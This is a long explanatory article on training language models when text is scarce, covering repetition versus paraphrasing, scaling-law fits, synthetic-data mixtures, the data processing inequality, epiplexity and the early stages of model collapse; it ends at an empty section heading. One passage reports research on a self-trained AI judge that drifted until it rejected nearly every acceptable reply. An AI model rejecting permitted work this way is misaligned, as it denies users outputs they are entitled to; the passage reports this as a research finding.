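1. New text helps by diminishing amounts. With Hoffmann's fitted β of 0.28, each doubling of the text cuts the last term of the loss formula by about 18%.
2. Exact repeats lose their value faster than new text does.
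3. Restatements that differ from one another lose their value more slowly than exact repeats.
4. Once the stock of text is fixed, varied restatements are therefore worth more than extra passes.

The first two steps have good experimental support. The third is much less settled, partly because studies of "diversity" measure different things.

### Four kinds of variety

Suppose a web page gives the melting point of a compound as 114 °C. Other documents can differ from it in four ways:

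- Wording: another page says that the compound turns liquid at 114 °C.
- Format: the same figure appears in a table, a textbook exercise or a forum answer.
- Topic: another page is about volcanoes.
- Fact: another page gives the melting point of a different compound.

A larger crawl of the web adds variety as well as volume, because new web pages usually bring all four kinds of variety. A faithful rewrite changes only the wording and format.

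Researchers measure variety in different ways. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared the range of words in each collection. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, measured how close each document is in meaning to its nearest neighbour. DatologyAI mainly uses the term to mean the number of styles and formats in which a model rewrites a page.

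### What a repeated page is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, some of them for hundreds of passes. They assumed that each repeat of a text is worth roughly a fifteenth less than the one before. Adding up these shrinking amounts gives an effective quantity of text, D′, which replaces D in Hoffmann's formula:

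D′ = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15.

| Passes | Repeats (R) | Equivalent in new text (D′) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | U |
| 4 | 3 | 3.7U |
| 16 | 15 | 10.5U |
| 40 | 39 | 14.9U |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 16U |

The largest model fitted this pattern well. Its loss after four passes through 44 billion tokens was only 0.5% higher than after one pass through 178 billion.

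The formula also shows how useful rewritten text must be to improve on another pass over the original. After 4 passes, another pass adds about 0.79U, so rewritten text is a better choice only if it is nearly as useful as new text. After 40 passes, another adds only 0.07U, so almost any useful rewording would be an improvement. The case for variety is therefore strong for a language with very little written material and weaker for English web text that a developer has used once or twice.

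### When another pass does harm

In the formula, D′ never falls, but Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise in some of their experiments when they used too many passes. They acknowledged that their formula doesn't model this. For a model whose loss rose partway through 44 passes, the formula predicted a final loss that was much too low.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, treat repeated tokens as fully useful but add a penalty for overfitting. Its simplest version is:

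penalty = P × R × N/U

P is a fitted constant and N is the number of parameters. The penalty is larger for bigger models and for smaller collections of text. This simple version fits the 2023 experiments better than the 2023 formula does. A more detailed version, in which each extra pass does more damage than the last, fits even better.

With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed computing budget, the best model under the older formula had 950 million parameters and was trained for seven passes over the data. Lovelace and colleagues instead recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. They trained both models, and the larger one had lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), 17.7 compared with 19.3.

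Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided relying on a fitted formula for the value of a repeat. For each run with repeated text, they found the amount of new text that would have produced the same loss. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a new one after roughly this many passes:

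2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

Here D counts all training tokens, including repeats. The measured figure was four or five passes for models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and about ten for those with 300. The 2023 formula puts the same point at about 25 passes. Chai and Xiong used models with at most 361 million parameters for this comparison, so their numbers may not apply to large models. But about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check did worse than a single pass through the same text, and the 2023 formula can't produce that result with any value of R*.

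The order of the repeats also mattered. Training on each block of text several times in a row gave a much higher loss than spreading the repeats out, even though the text and the number of passes were the same.

Some kinds of text also tolerate repetition better than others. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that mathematical text was fairly robust to repetition, while results on Wikipedia text got sharply worse beyond two repeats. This may be because an encyclopedia has different facts in every article, while many mathematical problems use the same few methods. If so, repeating encyclopedia articles is a poor substitute for adding new ones.

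### Getting more from the same words

How much repetition harms a model depends on how developers train it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) studies training on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. With standard settings, too many passes over the data raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Kim and colleagues then increased weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero and makes it harder for the model to memorise incidental details of the text. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, bigger models kept improving. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions, a technique called ensembling, improved the results further. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to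 match the best result this approach could reach with unlimited computing. That figure is an extrapolation, but the models they trained did improve without any change to the text.

One possible reason is that each model learns different features of the same documents. If so, variety among the models provides some of the benefit that people usually expect from variety in the text.

In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) propose a formula in which a fixed stock of text sets a maximum useful model size. Beyond that size, larger models perform worse even with unlimited computing. They add that any fit of the formula holds only for one training method, which may explain why Kim and colleagues didn't observe such a limit.

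The most recent test also supports changing the method. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 million tokens. When they followed Lovelace and colleagues' approach and used the same settings at every scale, the loss stopped falling at a modest amount of compute and then rose. The loss kept falling when they adjusted the settings for model size and number of passes and added ensembling, and their final perplexity was 14% lower than the earlier approach's best.

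These are tiny amounts of text by the standards of current models. Even so, when rewriting beats repetition in an experiment, part of the apparent benefit of variety may come from a weak comparison if the researchers used standard weight decay when training on the repeated text.

### Repeats against paraphrases

In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) tested the third step of the argument by measuring repeats and paraphrases on the same scale. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. For some models they repeated the original documents, and for others they had a small chat model write up to 16 paraphrases of each document, as questions, worked mathematics, encyclopedia text, lists of frequently asked questions or tables.

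They kept the shape of the 2023 formula but let R* vary with the size of the model and the amount of unique text. R* is also the ceiling on what extra passes or paraphrases can add, as a multiple of the original text. Their fitted constants imply these ceilings for a model with 20 unique tokens per parameter:

| Parameters | Most that repeats can add | Most that paraphrases can add |
|---|---|---|
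| 50 million | 11U | 18U |
| 190 million | 6U | 3U |
| 600 million | 4U | 0.7U |

Paraphrasing works better than the alternative for the smallest model but clearly worse for the largest, even though Qin and colleagues didn't count the computing needed to write the paraphrases. They also conclude that paraphrasing is ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more, but they extrapolated this from models less than a tenth that size.

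The comparison may be unfair to paraphrases in another way. Sixteen paraphrases of each document, if as long as the original, would make up 94% of the training text, but the models were tested on predicting ordinary documents. A model trained mostly on question lists and tables gets less practice at predicting ordinary documents than one trained repeatedly on the originals. A more balanced mixture might do better.

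Researchers also disagree about how to measure the value of a repeat. Qin and colleagues estimated it from a fitted formula and found that it falls as the number of tokens per parameter rises. Chai and Xiong measured it against actual runs on new text and found that it rises with that ratio. They point out that where the loss curve is nearly flat, a small error in the formula becomes a large error in the estimated value of a token. The exact ceilings are therefore doubtful, though the runs on paraphrased text did level off.

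These results conflict less with Yu and Xiong's than they first seem to. Yu and Xiong found that rewriting beat repetition in a 1.1-billion-parameter model, but they trained it on only about 2 unique tokens per parameter. At that ratio, Qin and colleagues' constants imply ceilings of about 8U for repeats and 11U for paraphrases. Varied wording may well help most when text is very scarce for the size of the model.

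### Why a stronger model may gain less

Kazdan and colleagues offer a possible reason why paraphrases help larger models less. They translated 1,000 educational web pages into Chinese, French and German, then calculated the gradient for each version, the direction in which training on it would change the model's parameters. In weaker models, the gradients of a page and its translation were no more alike than those of two unrelated English pages. In stronger models, they were more alike. So as a model gets better at recognising meaning, training on a restatement becomes more like training on an exact repeat.

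But a model may treat two pages on the same subject as more alike than two unrelated pages and still fail to connect a particular fact across them. In Gaber and colleagues' bilingual models, training on a fact in one language barely helped with questions about it in the other.

Lee and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. Paraphrases helped only their models with 7 billion parameters or more. They tested whether a model had learned a few particular documents, while Qin and colleagues tested how well it predicted text in general. A tenth paraphrase of a page could easily make a larger model better at answering questions about that page while barely improving its general prediction.

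### Mixing natural and rewritten text

Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. They compared unfiltered web text, three kinds of synthetic text, and mixtures. They generated the synthetic text with a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Synthetic text | Alone, compared with web text | Best share in a mixture with web text |
|---|---|---|
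| Web pages rewritten in clear prose | No better | About 30% |
| Web pages rewritten as questions and answers | No better | About 50% in small runs, falling to 30% in larger ones |
| New textbooks on topics from the web | Clearly worse | Often under 5% in small runs, higher in larger ones |

In the larger runs, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on one-third textbooks overtook one trained on web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a model trained on two-thirds textbooks did worse.

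This is good evidence that some form of variety helps. A mixture did better than either of its parts, and the models were trained on equal amounts of text, so volume can't explain the difference. Mixed text gives the model both clean explanations and the untidy writing that makes up much of the web.

The study is weaker evidence about what to do when text runs out. The researchers had plenty of web text, so the rewritten pages weren't replacing repeated ones. The web text was also unfiltered, so some of the speed-up probably came from cleaning it up.

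Vocabulary didn't explain the results either. Web text had a wider vocabulary than the synthetic text, and its word distribution was closer to that of the tests, yet the mixtures did better. Kang and colleagues conclude that a good mixture depends on a more complicated balance between quality and diversity. They also found that larger models benefited less from a high proportion of synthetic text, which fits the pattern in Qin and colleagues' results.

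### A trillion tokens

In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, DatologyAI claims that diversity matters more as training gets longer. It trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, about fifty times the optimal amount for its size. Each run with synthetic text used 60% web tokens and 40% synthetic tokens.

| Synthetic part of the training text | Average score on 14 tests |
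|---|---|
| None | 50.7% |
| Cosmopedia's textbooks, blog posts and stories | 52.2% |
| Web pages rewritten as questions and answers | 52.5% |
| Nemotron-Synth, with pages rewritten in several formats | 54.3% |
| BeyondWeb, with a wider range of styles and formats | 57.4% |

We would expect this order if variety of format matters. BeyondWeb's lead over plain web text also kept growing during training, while the models trained on the other synthetic collections began to overfit.

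But the collections also differ in the quality of their source pages. Nemotron-Synth and BeyondWeb started from selected high-quality pages, while the question-and-answer text came from ordinary web pages. In DatologyAI's shorter experiments, rewriting good pages instead of poor ones made little difference. Page quality therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though its effect over a trillion tokens is unknown.

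Cosmopedia contains about 27 billion tokens, so training on 400 billion took around 15 passes, and its fading benefit could come from repetition instead of its narrow style. In a shorter run with an 8-billion-parameter model, Cosmopedia needed fewer than three passes, and its lead over web text still levelled off. That is better evidence that the narrow style limits the benefit, though it doesn't separate the effect of style from that of topic or of the facts in the textbooks.

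### Changing the wording but not the facts

Researchers could measure how much each kind of variety matters by fixing the number of training tokens and separately changing the number of source documents and the number of versions of each one. None of the web-text experiments above does this across a full range of combinations.

Two methods change the form of a text without adding facts. Chai and Xiong split repeated text into different tokens on different passes, so "melting" might be one token on one pass and "melt" and "ing" on another. This helped only when the text was repeated many times. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that hiding random parts of the input during some of the training improved models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, even when they were trained with strong weight decay. Neither method can add knowledge from a rewriter, so both results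 support the idea that form matters when text is scarce.

Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies are still the cleanest test of wording, because the researchers controlled every fact. Varied wording helped the model use what it had stored rather than store more, which is a reason not to settle the question by loss alone. A developer who wants better answers about rare facts may need several versions of a page, even if those versions do little for general prediction.

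Those versions still take up space in a training run. If a developer has plenty of documents and writes ten versions of each, a run of fixed length covers only a tenth as many documents, so the wording is more varied but the range of facts is narrower. If the stock is fixed and the run would otherwise repeat it ten times, replacing the repeats with new versions doesn't reduce the number of documents covered.

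### The ceiling on restatements

Kazdan and colleagues give a simple formula for how restatements run out of value. If n documents express K different meanings, the number of effectively independent documents is:

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

Here ρ is the share of the training signal that depends on meaning instead of surface form. Suppose a developer writes 16 versions of each of a million documents. The 16 million versions are worth about 6.2 million independent documents if ρ is 0.1, but only 1.8 million if ρ is 0.5. Adding more versions can't raise the total above K/ρ, where K is the number of distinct documents, and this ceiling falls as models improve and respond more to meaning.

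The formula is unsuitable for setting a budget. It describes how similar the training signals are at a single moment. Applied to exact repeats, it would imply that a second pass is almost worthless, but in experiments that pass is nearly as good as new text. Kazdan and colleagues also couldn't train models large enough to test restatements directly, so they used exact repeats instead. They did find a shortage of variety in the rewritten pages from REWIRE, an existing synthetic collection. Near-duplicates in meaning became unexpectedly common there at about a tenth of the size at which they did in natural web text.

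SynthLLM, a 2025 method from a team that included Microsoft researchers, tries to avoid this by combining concepts from several documents. In experiments on mathematics, its improvements slowed at around 300 billion tokens. Based on the fitted curves, performance would peak at about 1 trillion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters and 4 trillion for one with 3 billion, so the larger model again needed less synthetic text to reach its peak.

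Combining documents can raise the ceiling because it can increase K as well as the number of versions. A hundredth paraphrase of the chemist's table does not increase K, but comparing the table with one from another laboratory might.

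## Whether computation alone can create new information

A reader who compares two laboratories' tables of melting points might notice that one laboratory's figures are always about a degree higher. Neither table states this, but together they imply it. Whether a written comparison of the tables adds information depends on how we measure information. It adds none by the standard measure, and a short theorem seems to show that the same is true of anything a model writes using only its training text. But the comparison can add information by a newer measure that accounts for the computation needed to reach a conclusion.

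### The data processing inequality

Claude Shannon introduced the standard measure in 1948. The entropy of an unknown quantity X, written H(X), is roughly the number of yes-or-no answers it takes, on average, to find out its value. The mutual information between X and some data D is the amount by which knowing D reduces that uncertainty:

I(X;D) = H(X) − H(X given D)

Let X be a fact about the world, D a set of documents and Z a model trained on them. Writing X → D → Z means that the fact can influence the model only through the documents. The data processing inequality is then:

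if X → D → Z, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D)

In words, a model can't contain more information about the fact than its documents do. To prove this, we split the information that D and Z jointly carry about X in two ways:

I(X; D and Z) = I(X;D) + I(X;Z given D)

I(X; D and Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D given Z)

The last term in the first line is zero, because someone who has the documents learns nothing more about the fact from a model trained on them. So I(X;Z) equals I(X;D) minus I(X;D given Z). Mutual information is never negative, so I(X;Z) can't be larger than I(X;D).

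For example, suppose a compound is equally likely to melt above or below 100 °C, so the answer is worth 1 bit. A chemist's notebook gives the right answer 90% of the time. For a source that is wrong with probability e, the information is:

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

With e = 0.1, the notebook carries 0.53 bits of information about the compound. If a typist copies the entry and makes a mistake 10% of the time, the copy is right 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. A model with no other information about the compound could rewrite the notebook a thousand times, and all thousand versions together would still carry at most 0.53 bits.

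Generating text at random doesn't avoid this limit, because the random choices are unrelated to the melting point. The blogger dblalock notes that many papers report that one model's output is useful for training another, even though the inequality implies that the output can't contain information that was missing from the first model's training set. Sometimes the output helps because the first model had a better training set than the second.

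That explanation doesn't cover cases where nobody adds outside knowledge. But the inequality only sets an upper limit on mutual information, and a model can be well below it. Mutual information also doesn't measure whether a model can use what it contains. Allen-Zhu and Li's model had memorised nearly everything in its single biography of each person but could answer few questions about those people. Rewording and shuffling the biographies largely fixed this, even though the mutual information could hardly rise.

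### Adding an external signal

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, use the inequality to explain why synthetic data sometimes helps a model and sometimes harms it. They start with a closed loop, in which a model Zₜ writes text and the next model Zₜ₊₁ trains only on that text. The fact can influence the new model only through the old one, so:

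I(X;Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X;Zₜ)

At best, the new model contains as much information about the fact as the old one. In practice it usually contains less, and researchers have run many experiments on what happens after several rounds.

Li and colleagues then add an external signal S, such as a test result or a fixed set of marking criteria, which affects what the model learns. The model now depends on both D and S, so the ceiling becomes:

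I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D) + I(X;S given D)

The last term is the information about the fact that the signal adds to the documents. A photocopy of the first notebook would add nothing. If a second chemist measures the compound independently and is also right 90% of the time, the two notebooks together carry 0.74 bits. The second notebook therefore adds 0.21 bits, less than the 0.53 it would carry alone, because the two chemists usually agree.

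For repeated training, the equivalent formula is:

I(X;Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X;Zₜ) + I(X;S given Zₜ)

Here an external signal only has to contain something the current model lacks, so an old document can serve as one if the model failed to learn from it the first time. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' method, the model was given source documents when it wrote new ones, and the final model was also trained on the originals. No new facts entered the collection, but the loop wasn't closed, because the source documents could still supply something the model lacked. Li and colleagues' claim that synthetic data helps only when there is an external signal is much easier to accept if source documents count as one.

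### A judge that drifted

A closed loop went wrong when Li and colleagues were training a model to judge whether replies met a user's requirements, such as being concise or following a requested format. In one version, the judge had to infer the requirements from the conversation without being given the correct ones. They then trained it repeatedly on its own earlier verdicts.

The judge accepted fewer replies after each round, until it rejected nearly everything, even though the replies hadn't changed. Each criticism looked plausible on its own, so someone reading a few verdicts might not have noticed anything wrong.

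This is a good illustration but weak evidence, because the researchers describe it as ongoing work and give no figures. The inequality also doesn't predict this failure. It is consistent with a judge staying as good as it was, and it doesn't explain why the judge would become stricter instead of more lenient.

A judge can be inconsistent and still be useful for training. In another test, Li and colleagues had a judge score 1,000 replies 16 times each. It gave the same verdict on every requirement all 16 times for only 24% of the replies. Yet a model trained with this judge's scores improved, including on tasks unlike its training tasks. They attribute this to random errors, which tend to cancel out over many examples, whereas a consistent bias accumulates.

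The theory gives little practical guidance on how much synthetic data to use. Li and colleagues call it primarily qualitative because it doesn't predict how many examples a method needs. They also take the signal as given and don't analyse how a verifier's mistakes spread through repeated training.

### Filters and proof checkers

dblalock argues that synthetic data succeeds mostly because of filtering, and treats the process as a form of rejection sampling, a standard statistical method. A model generates many examples, and a filter discards those that don't look like the data the developer wants. If the model produces every kind of example the developer wants at least occasionally, and the filter is good enough, this process can supply unlimited data.

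dblalock concludes that "we aren't limited by the information processing inequality". Taken literally, this is wrong, because the filter has to get its standard from somewhere. If a chemist throws out the false melting points, the chemist is an external signal. If the filter is another model, it brings in whatever that model learned from its own training data.

But some filters use only computation. In one of dblalock's examples, a model that writes programming puzzles and solutions learned to solve far more puzzles when it trained only on solutions that worked. A computer can check whether a program works by running it, without consulting anyone or measuring anything.

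Li and colleagues count such checks as external signals, along with proof checkers in mathematics. This is hard to reconcile with their formula. If the training text already includes the axioms and the proof checker's rules, the checker's verdict on any proof follows from the text, so I(X;S given D) is zero. By Shannon's measure, a mathematician who knows the axioms learns nothing from a proof either, because the axioms already settle whether the theorem is true.

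The number 8,633 is the product of two primes, 89 and 97. Once you know the number, its factors add zero bits of information, because no other pair of primes has the same product. But someone who tries the primes in order has to rule out 23 of them before reaching 89. Nobody knows how to factor a 600-digit product of two large primes on ordinary computers in a reasonable time. Being told the factors would be extremely useful, and anyone could check them with one multiplication.

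Shannon's measure gives the note no value because it does not count the computation needed to work things out. To explain how calculation can help a model, we need a measure that does.

### Epiplexity

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of information for learners with limited computing power. The classical measures assume that the learner's computing power is unlimited, which is never true of a real learner.

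Imagine sending a dataset X to someone in two parts. The first is a program P that predicts the data and has to run within a time limit T. The second is the extra information the recipient needs to correct the program's predictions. Finzi and colleagues choose the program that makes the total as short as possible:

total = length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X))

Here P(X) is the probability the program gives to the actual data. For the best program, the first term is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure a learner can extract within the time limit. The second term is the data's time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that learner.

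A string of alternating zeros and ones has low time-bounded entropy and low epiplexity, because a very short program predicts it perfectly. A list of random passwords has high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no program can do better than treating every character as equally likely. Ordinary text has a lot of both, because a model can learn grammar, facts and ways of reasoning from it but still can't predict exactly what a person will write next.

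Computation can increase these quantities. A pseudorandom number generator stretches a short random key into a long string of digits that look random. If the key is 128 bits long and the output is a million binary digits, the output's Shannon entropy is at most 128 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that for any reasonably fast learner without the key, the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, as cryptographers generally believe.

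That shows only that computation can create apparent randomness, which nobody can learn from. Their theorem about structure is much weaker. It shows that some datasets have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, and the base-2 logarithm of a trillion is only about 40. The claim that computation can create large amounts of learnable structure therefore depends on experiments.

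### Estimating it from loss curves

Nobody can search through every possible program, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks. They train a model on the data and record its loss on each batch just before it trains on that batch. They then add up how far each loss was above the final one:

epiplexity ≈ sum over training tokens of (loss when first read − final loss)

The estimate of structure is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. Suppose the loss is 3 bits per token for the first 500,000 tokens and 2 bits after that. The estimate is 500,000 bits of structure, and the remaining 2 bits per token are time-bounded entropy. If the loss had stayed at 3 bits, the model would have learned nothing and the estimate would be zero. If it had dropped to 2 bits after 1,000 tokens, the estimate would be only 1,000 bits, because the pattern was easy to learn.

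A badly trained model learns slowly, which inflates the area. Finzi and colleagues try different model sizes and training settings to find the shortest total description, but they acknowledge that the estimate isn't rigorous. They also use a stricter method, which *Requential Coding* (2026) sets out in full. It trains a student model on text sampled from a series of teacher models and adds up how much the teachers' predictions differ from the student's at each step. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank datasets in a similar order.

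Finzi and colleagues also derive a formula for estimating epiplexity from the kind of scaling law that Hoffmann fitted. With Hoffmann's constants, a trillion tokens of text and unlimited computing, the formula gives an epiplexity of about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes. That is about 3% of the total description, and the rest is unpredictable detail. Under the same formula, doubling the amount of text increases its epiplexity by about 64%.

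A fixed collection of text limits how much structure a model can extract, even with unlimited computing. Finzi and colleagues argue for synthetic data on the grounds that running a program can produce new data with its own structure.

### Three simple rules

They tested this with cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules.

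Finzi and colleagues trained language models of different widths and depths to predict what a row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps. For each of three rules, they measured the information in 100 million tokens of output.

| Rule | A cell's new value | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | 1 if its left neighbour differs from "this cell or its right neighbour is 1" | High | Low |
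| 54 | 1 if its own value differs from "either neighbour is 1" | Medium | High |

In the table, each statement in quotation marks counts as 1 if true and 0 if false.

Rule 15 flips every value and moves it one place to the right. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, so the result is the original row moved 48 places. The models learned this quickly. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, their loss kept falling slowly as they used more computation. This rule produces small patterns that travel along the row and change when they collide, so a model can predict better by learning how the patterns behave.

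The three rules are equally short, and a computer does the same number of steps for each, but only one produced data with a lot of learnable structure. Computation can therefore create such structure, but a large amount of computation doesn't guarantee it.

The amount of structure also depends on the learner. In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues let some models write out intermediate rows before giving the final one. Beyond a certain amount of computing, these models suddenly did better than those that gave the final row directly, and the epiplexity fell sharply. They had probably learned to apply the simple rule step by step, so they no longer needed all the patterns. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be unusual for natural data, where more computing generally reveals more structure.

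### Hidden cells

Another of their experiments shows what computation can and cannot do. They applied rule 30 for four steps to rows of 32 cells and hid between zero and five cells of the starting row from the model. The model had to predict the final row one cell at a time.

With five cells hidden, there are 2⁵, or 32, possible starting rows. Finzi and colleagues' results are consistent with a model that computes the final row for each one, then rules out starting rows as it processes more of the actual final row. The program that produced the data had the whole starting row, so it never had to do this. A model that works this way has learned a method that was not part of that program. Epiplexity rose as more cells were hidden.

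The model's total loss on the final row levelled off at one bit per hidden cell, or 5 bits with five cells hidden. With more computing, the model could use each clue in the result as soon as it appeared, but it couldn't work out the hidden values before there was any clue to them. The computing needed to reach that level also grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

### Changing the order of the data

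Finzi and colleagues also found that a model can learn more from the same facts when they are given in a different order. They wrote out each game in a large collection of chess games in two ways, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the final position first.

By Shannon's measure, the moves-first and position-first versions contain the same information. But working out the moves from a position takes more understanding of the game than working out the position from the moves, which is easy. The position-first version was harder for the models to predict and had higher epiplexity.

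The researchers then trained both kinds of model further on two new tasks. The models did equally well on chess puzzles, but those that had seen the position first were much better at judging which player was ahead. Since both kinds had learned from the same games and only the order of the data differed, this supports the view that models have learned only part of what existing data contains. It also fits the effect of shuffling the sentences in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies.

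The measure may also explain why images are less useful for training than their volume suggests. In a test on small greyscale images, over 99% of the information was random detail such as exact pixel values. Text had less information in total but more learnable structure. Earlier comparisons between what a child sees and what a language model reads counted all the data, so they may have greatly overstated how much can be learned from vision. However, this test used raw pixels, and converting images into larger units raised the estimated epiplexity.

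### What a model's output can store

Gwern argues in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* that new models can benefit from training on older models' output. Gwern says the data processing inequality "means much less than meets the eye", partly because nobody can run the ideal method for extracting everything from a dataset.

Some of Gwern's reasons involve information from outside the model. If a person picks the best of 1,024 outputs, the choice adds at most 10 bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. People may also point out errors or use a model to summarise private documents that no other model will have access to. In Li and colleagues' terms, these are external signals that reach the new model through an old model's writing.

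Model output can also store computation. One example Gwern gives is chess games played by Stockfish, a very strong chess program. The rules of chess already determine the best moves, so the games add no information in Shannon's sense. But Stockfish has to search through an enormous number of positions to find good moves. A language model trained on its games can learn to play fairly well without doing the search.

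The same applies when a model makes several attempts at a problem and keeps the best one. Suppose it solves a problem 20% of the time and a program can check its answers. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. Training on the correct answers can teach the model to solve in one attempt problems that previously took several. The attempts use computing power, but the trained model doesn't have to repeat them.

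This kind of training is most valuable when an answer is hard to find. Finzi and colleagues similarly recommend avoiding synthetic data made by processes that a short, fast program could reverse. Rule 15 is easy to reverse, and its output contained little to learn. A plain paraphrase may be similar, since it takes little work to turn back into the original. A worked solution to a difficult problem is more promising. This is only a rough guide, because Finzi and colleagues' result covers exact, reversible transformations, and a paraphrase usually loses some details.

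### More structure isn't always useful

Epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns from data, whatever that structure is about. A model could learn a great deal from millions of games of an invented board game and be no better at chemistry. Finzi and colleagues say explicitly that high epiplexity doesn't mean the data will help with a particular task, and in their chess experiment the higher-epiplexity data improved performance on only one of the two tasks.

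The measure also doesn't depend on whether the data is true. Flights from the drone simulator that uses the wrong speed of sound could contain a lot of structure about how echoes behave in complicated rooms, but a model that learned all of it would still misjudge distances in a cold store.

There is some evidence that epiplexity is linked to general performance. Finzi and colleagues re-examined an experiment on selecting training text for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The selection method, which favoured text on which the model was improving fastest, led to better results on a range of tests and to higher estimated epiplexity. But this is one comparison, and none of their experiments measured the epiplexity of rewritten web pages. The researchers suggest that epiplexity could eventually guide developers in making synthetic data, but for now developers still have to train and test a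 model to find out whether rewriting a collection will help.

### Where computation stops

Finzi and colleagues' results don't contradict the data processing inequality. The inequality limits how much a model can know about some fact in the world, whereas their results concern epiplexity, which measures how much structure a learner with limited time can find in the data.

Suppose a compound melts at either 114 °C or 121 °C, and every document in the training set would be the same in both cases. Any program that runs on only those documents will produce the same output whichever figure is right, however long it runs. It may write a very good textbook on melting points, but it can't determine which figure is correct. To find out, someone has to heat the compound or find a document outside the training set that would differ between the two cases.

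Now suppose the documents do settle the matter, but only through a long chain of reasoning. A model with limited time may be unable to follow the whole chain whenever someone asks. If another program works through it once and writes down the conclusion, a model trained on that text can give the answer directly. The program has added no information in Shannon's sense, but it has made an implied fact usable, just as a proof does for a theorem that follows from known axioms.

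Computation on the medical literature could have found the link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, but testing that link still required a trial.

In principle, a computer could calculate a pure compound's melting point from the laws of physics and the structure of its molecules, without an experiment. Finzi and colleagues note that if computers could simulate natural processes precisely enough, synthetic data could replace all natural data. But they think simulating the world from basic physics would probably take more computing than any physically possible learner could have.

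Cheaper and better calculation will therefore let models work out some facts that people now have to measure. It will help least with facts that depend on particular events. A model can't work out from the laws of physics what a customer decided yesterday, or what a botanist wrote in a letter that nobody kept, unless its data contains some trace of it.

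## What happens when models train on their own output

A model that trains only on an earlier model's output can't learn more about the world than the earlier model contained. A theorem establishes this limit but doesn't determine how much the new model will lose. Researchers call this loss "model collapse." Rare content disappears first, and after enough rounds of such training, the rest gets worse too.

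### How rare values disappear

Suppose 100 people write down how they take their tea. Sixty take milk, thirty drink it black, nine add lemon and one adds butter. Collapse then works like this:

1. A model learns these shares exactly, so it gives butter a probability of 1%.
2. It writes 100 new statements at random, using those shares. The chance that none of them mentions butter is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.
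3. A second model learns only from the new statements. If none of them mentions butter, it gives butter a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back.
4. The second model writes 100 statements for a third, and so on.

Nothing pulls the shares back to their original values, so they drift at random until all 100 statements are the same, which takes about 140 rounds on average. Butter usually disappears much sooner, with a 73% chance of being gone within five rounds.

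Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the loss of rare values early collapse and the final stage late collapse. They show that the chance of an answer taking over equals its original share, so milk takes over 60% of the time. The tea model learns perfectly, so its only source of error is the limited sample used in each round. Real models have other sources of error, such as a model that may be too simple for its data or a training method that may favour some patterns over others.

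The same thing happens with a bell curve. If each model estimates the average and the spread from 100 samples and draws 100 more, the typical variance (the square of the spread) falls by about 1% a round. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance eventually shrinks to zero. *ForTIFAI* (2025) reports that collapse is much faster when the estimates contain random errors.

Total collapse can still be extremely slow. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers use the term, calculates that in a model like the tea example, the number of rounds before total collapse grows in proportion to the number of samples. At that rate, developers could train trillions of models before noticing anything.

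But a larger collection doesn't protect the rarest facts. If a fact appears in one document out of M, the chance that it is missing from the next M documents is (1 − 1/M)^M, which is about 37% whether M is a hundred or a trillion. This is only a toy calculation, since a language model can assign some probability to text it has never seen, and it may fail to learn a fact from a single document.

### From church towers to jackrabbits

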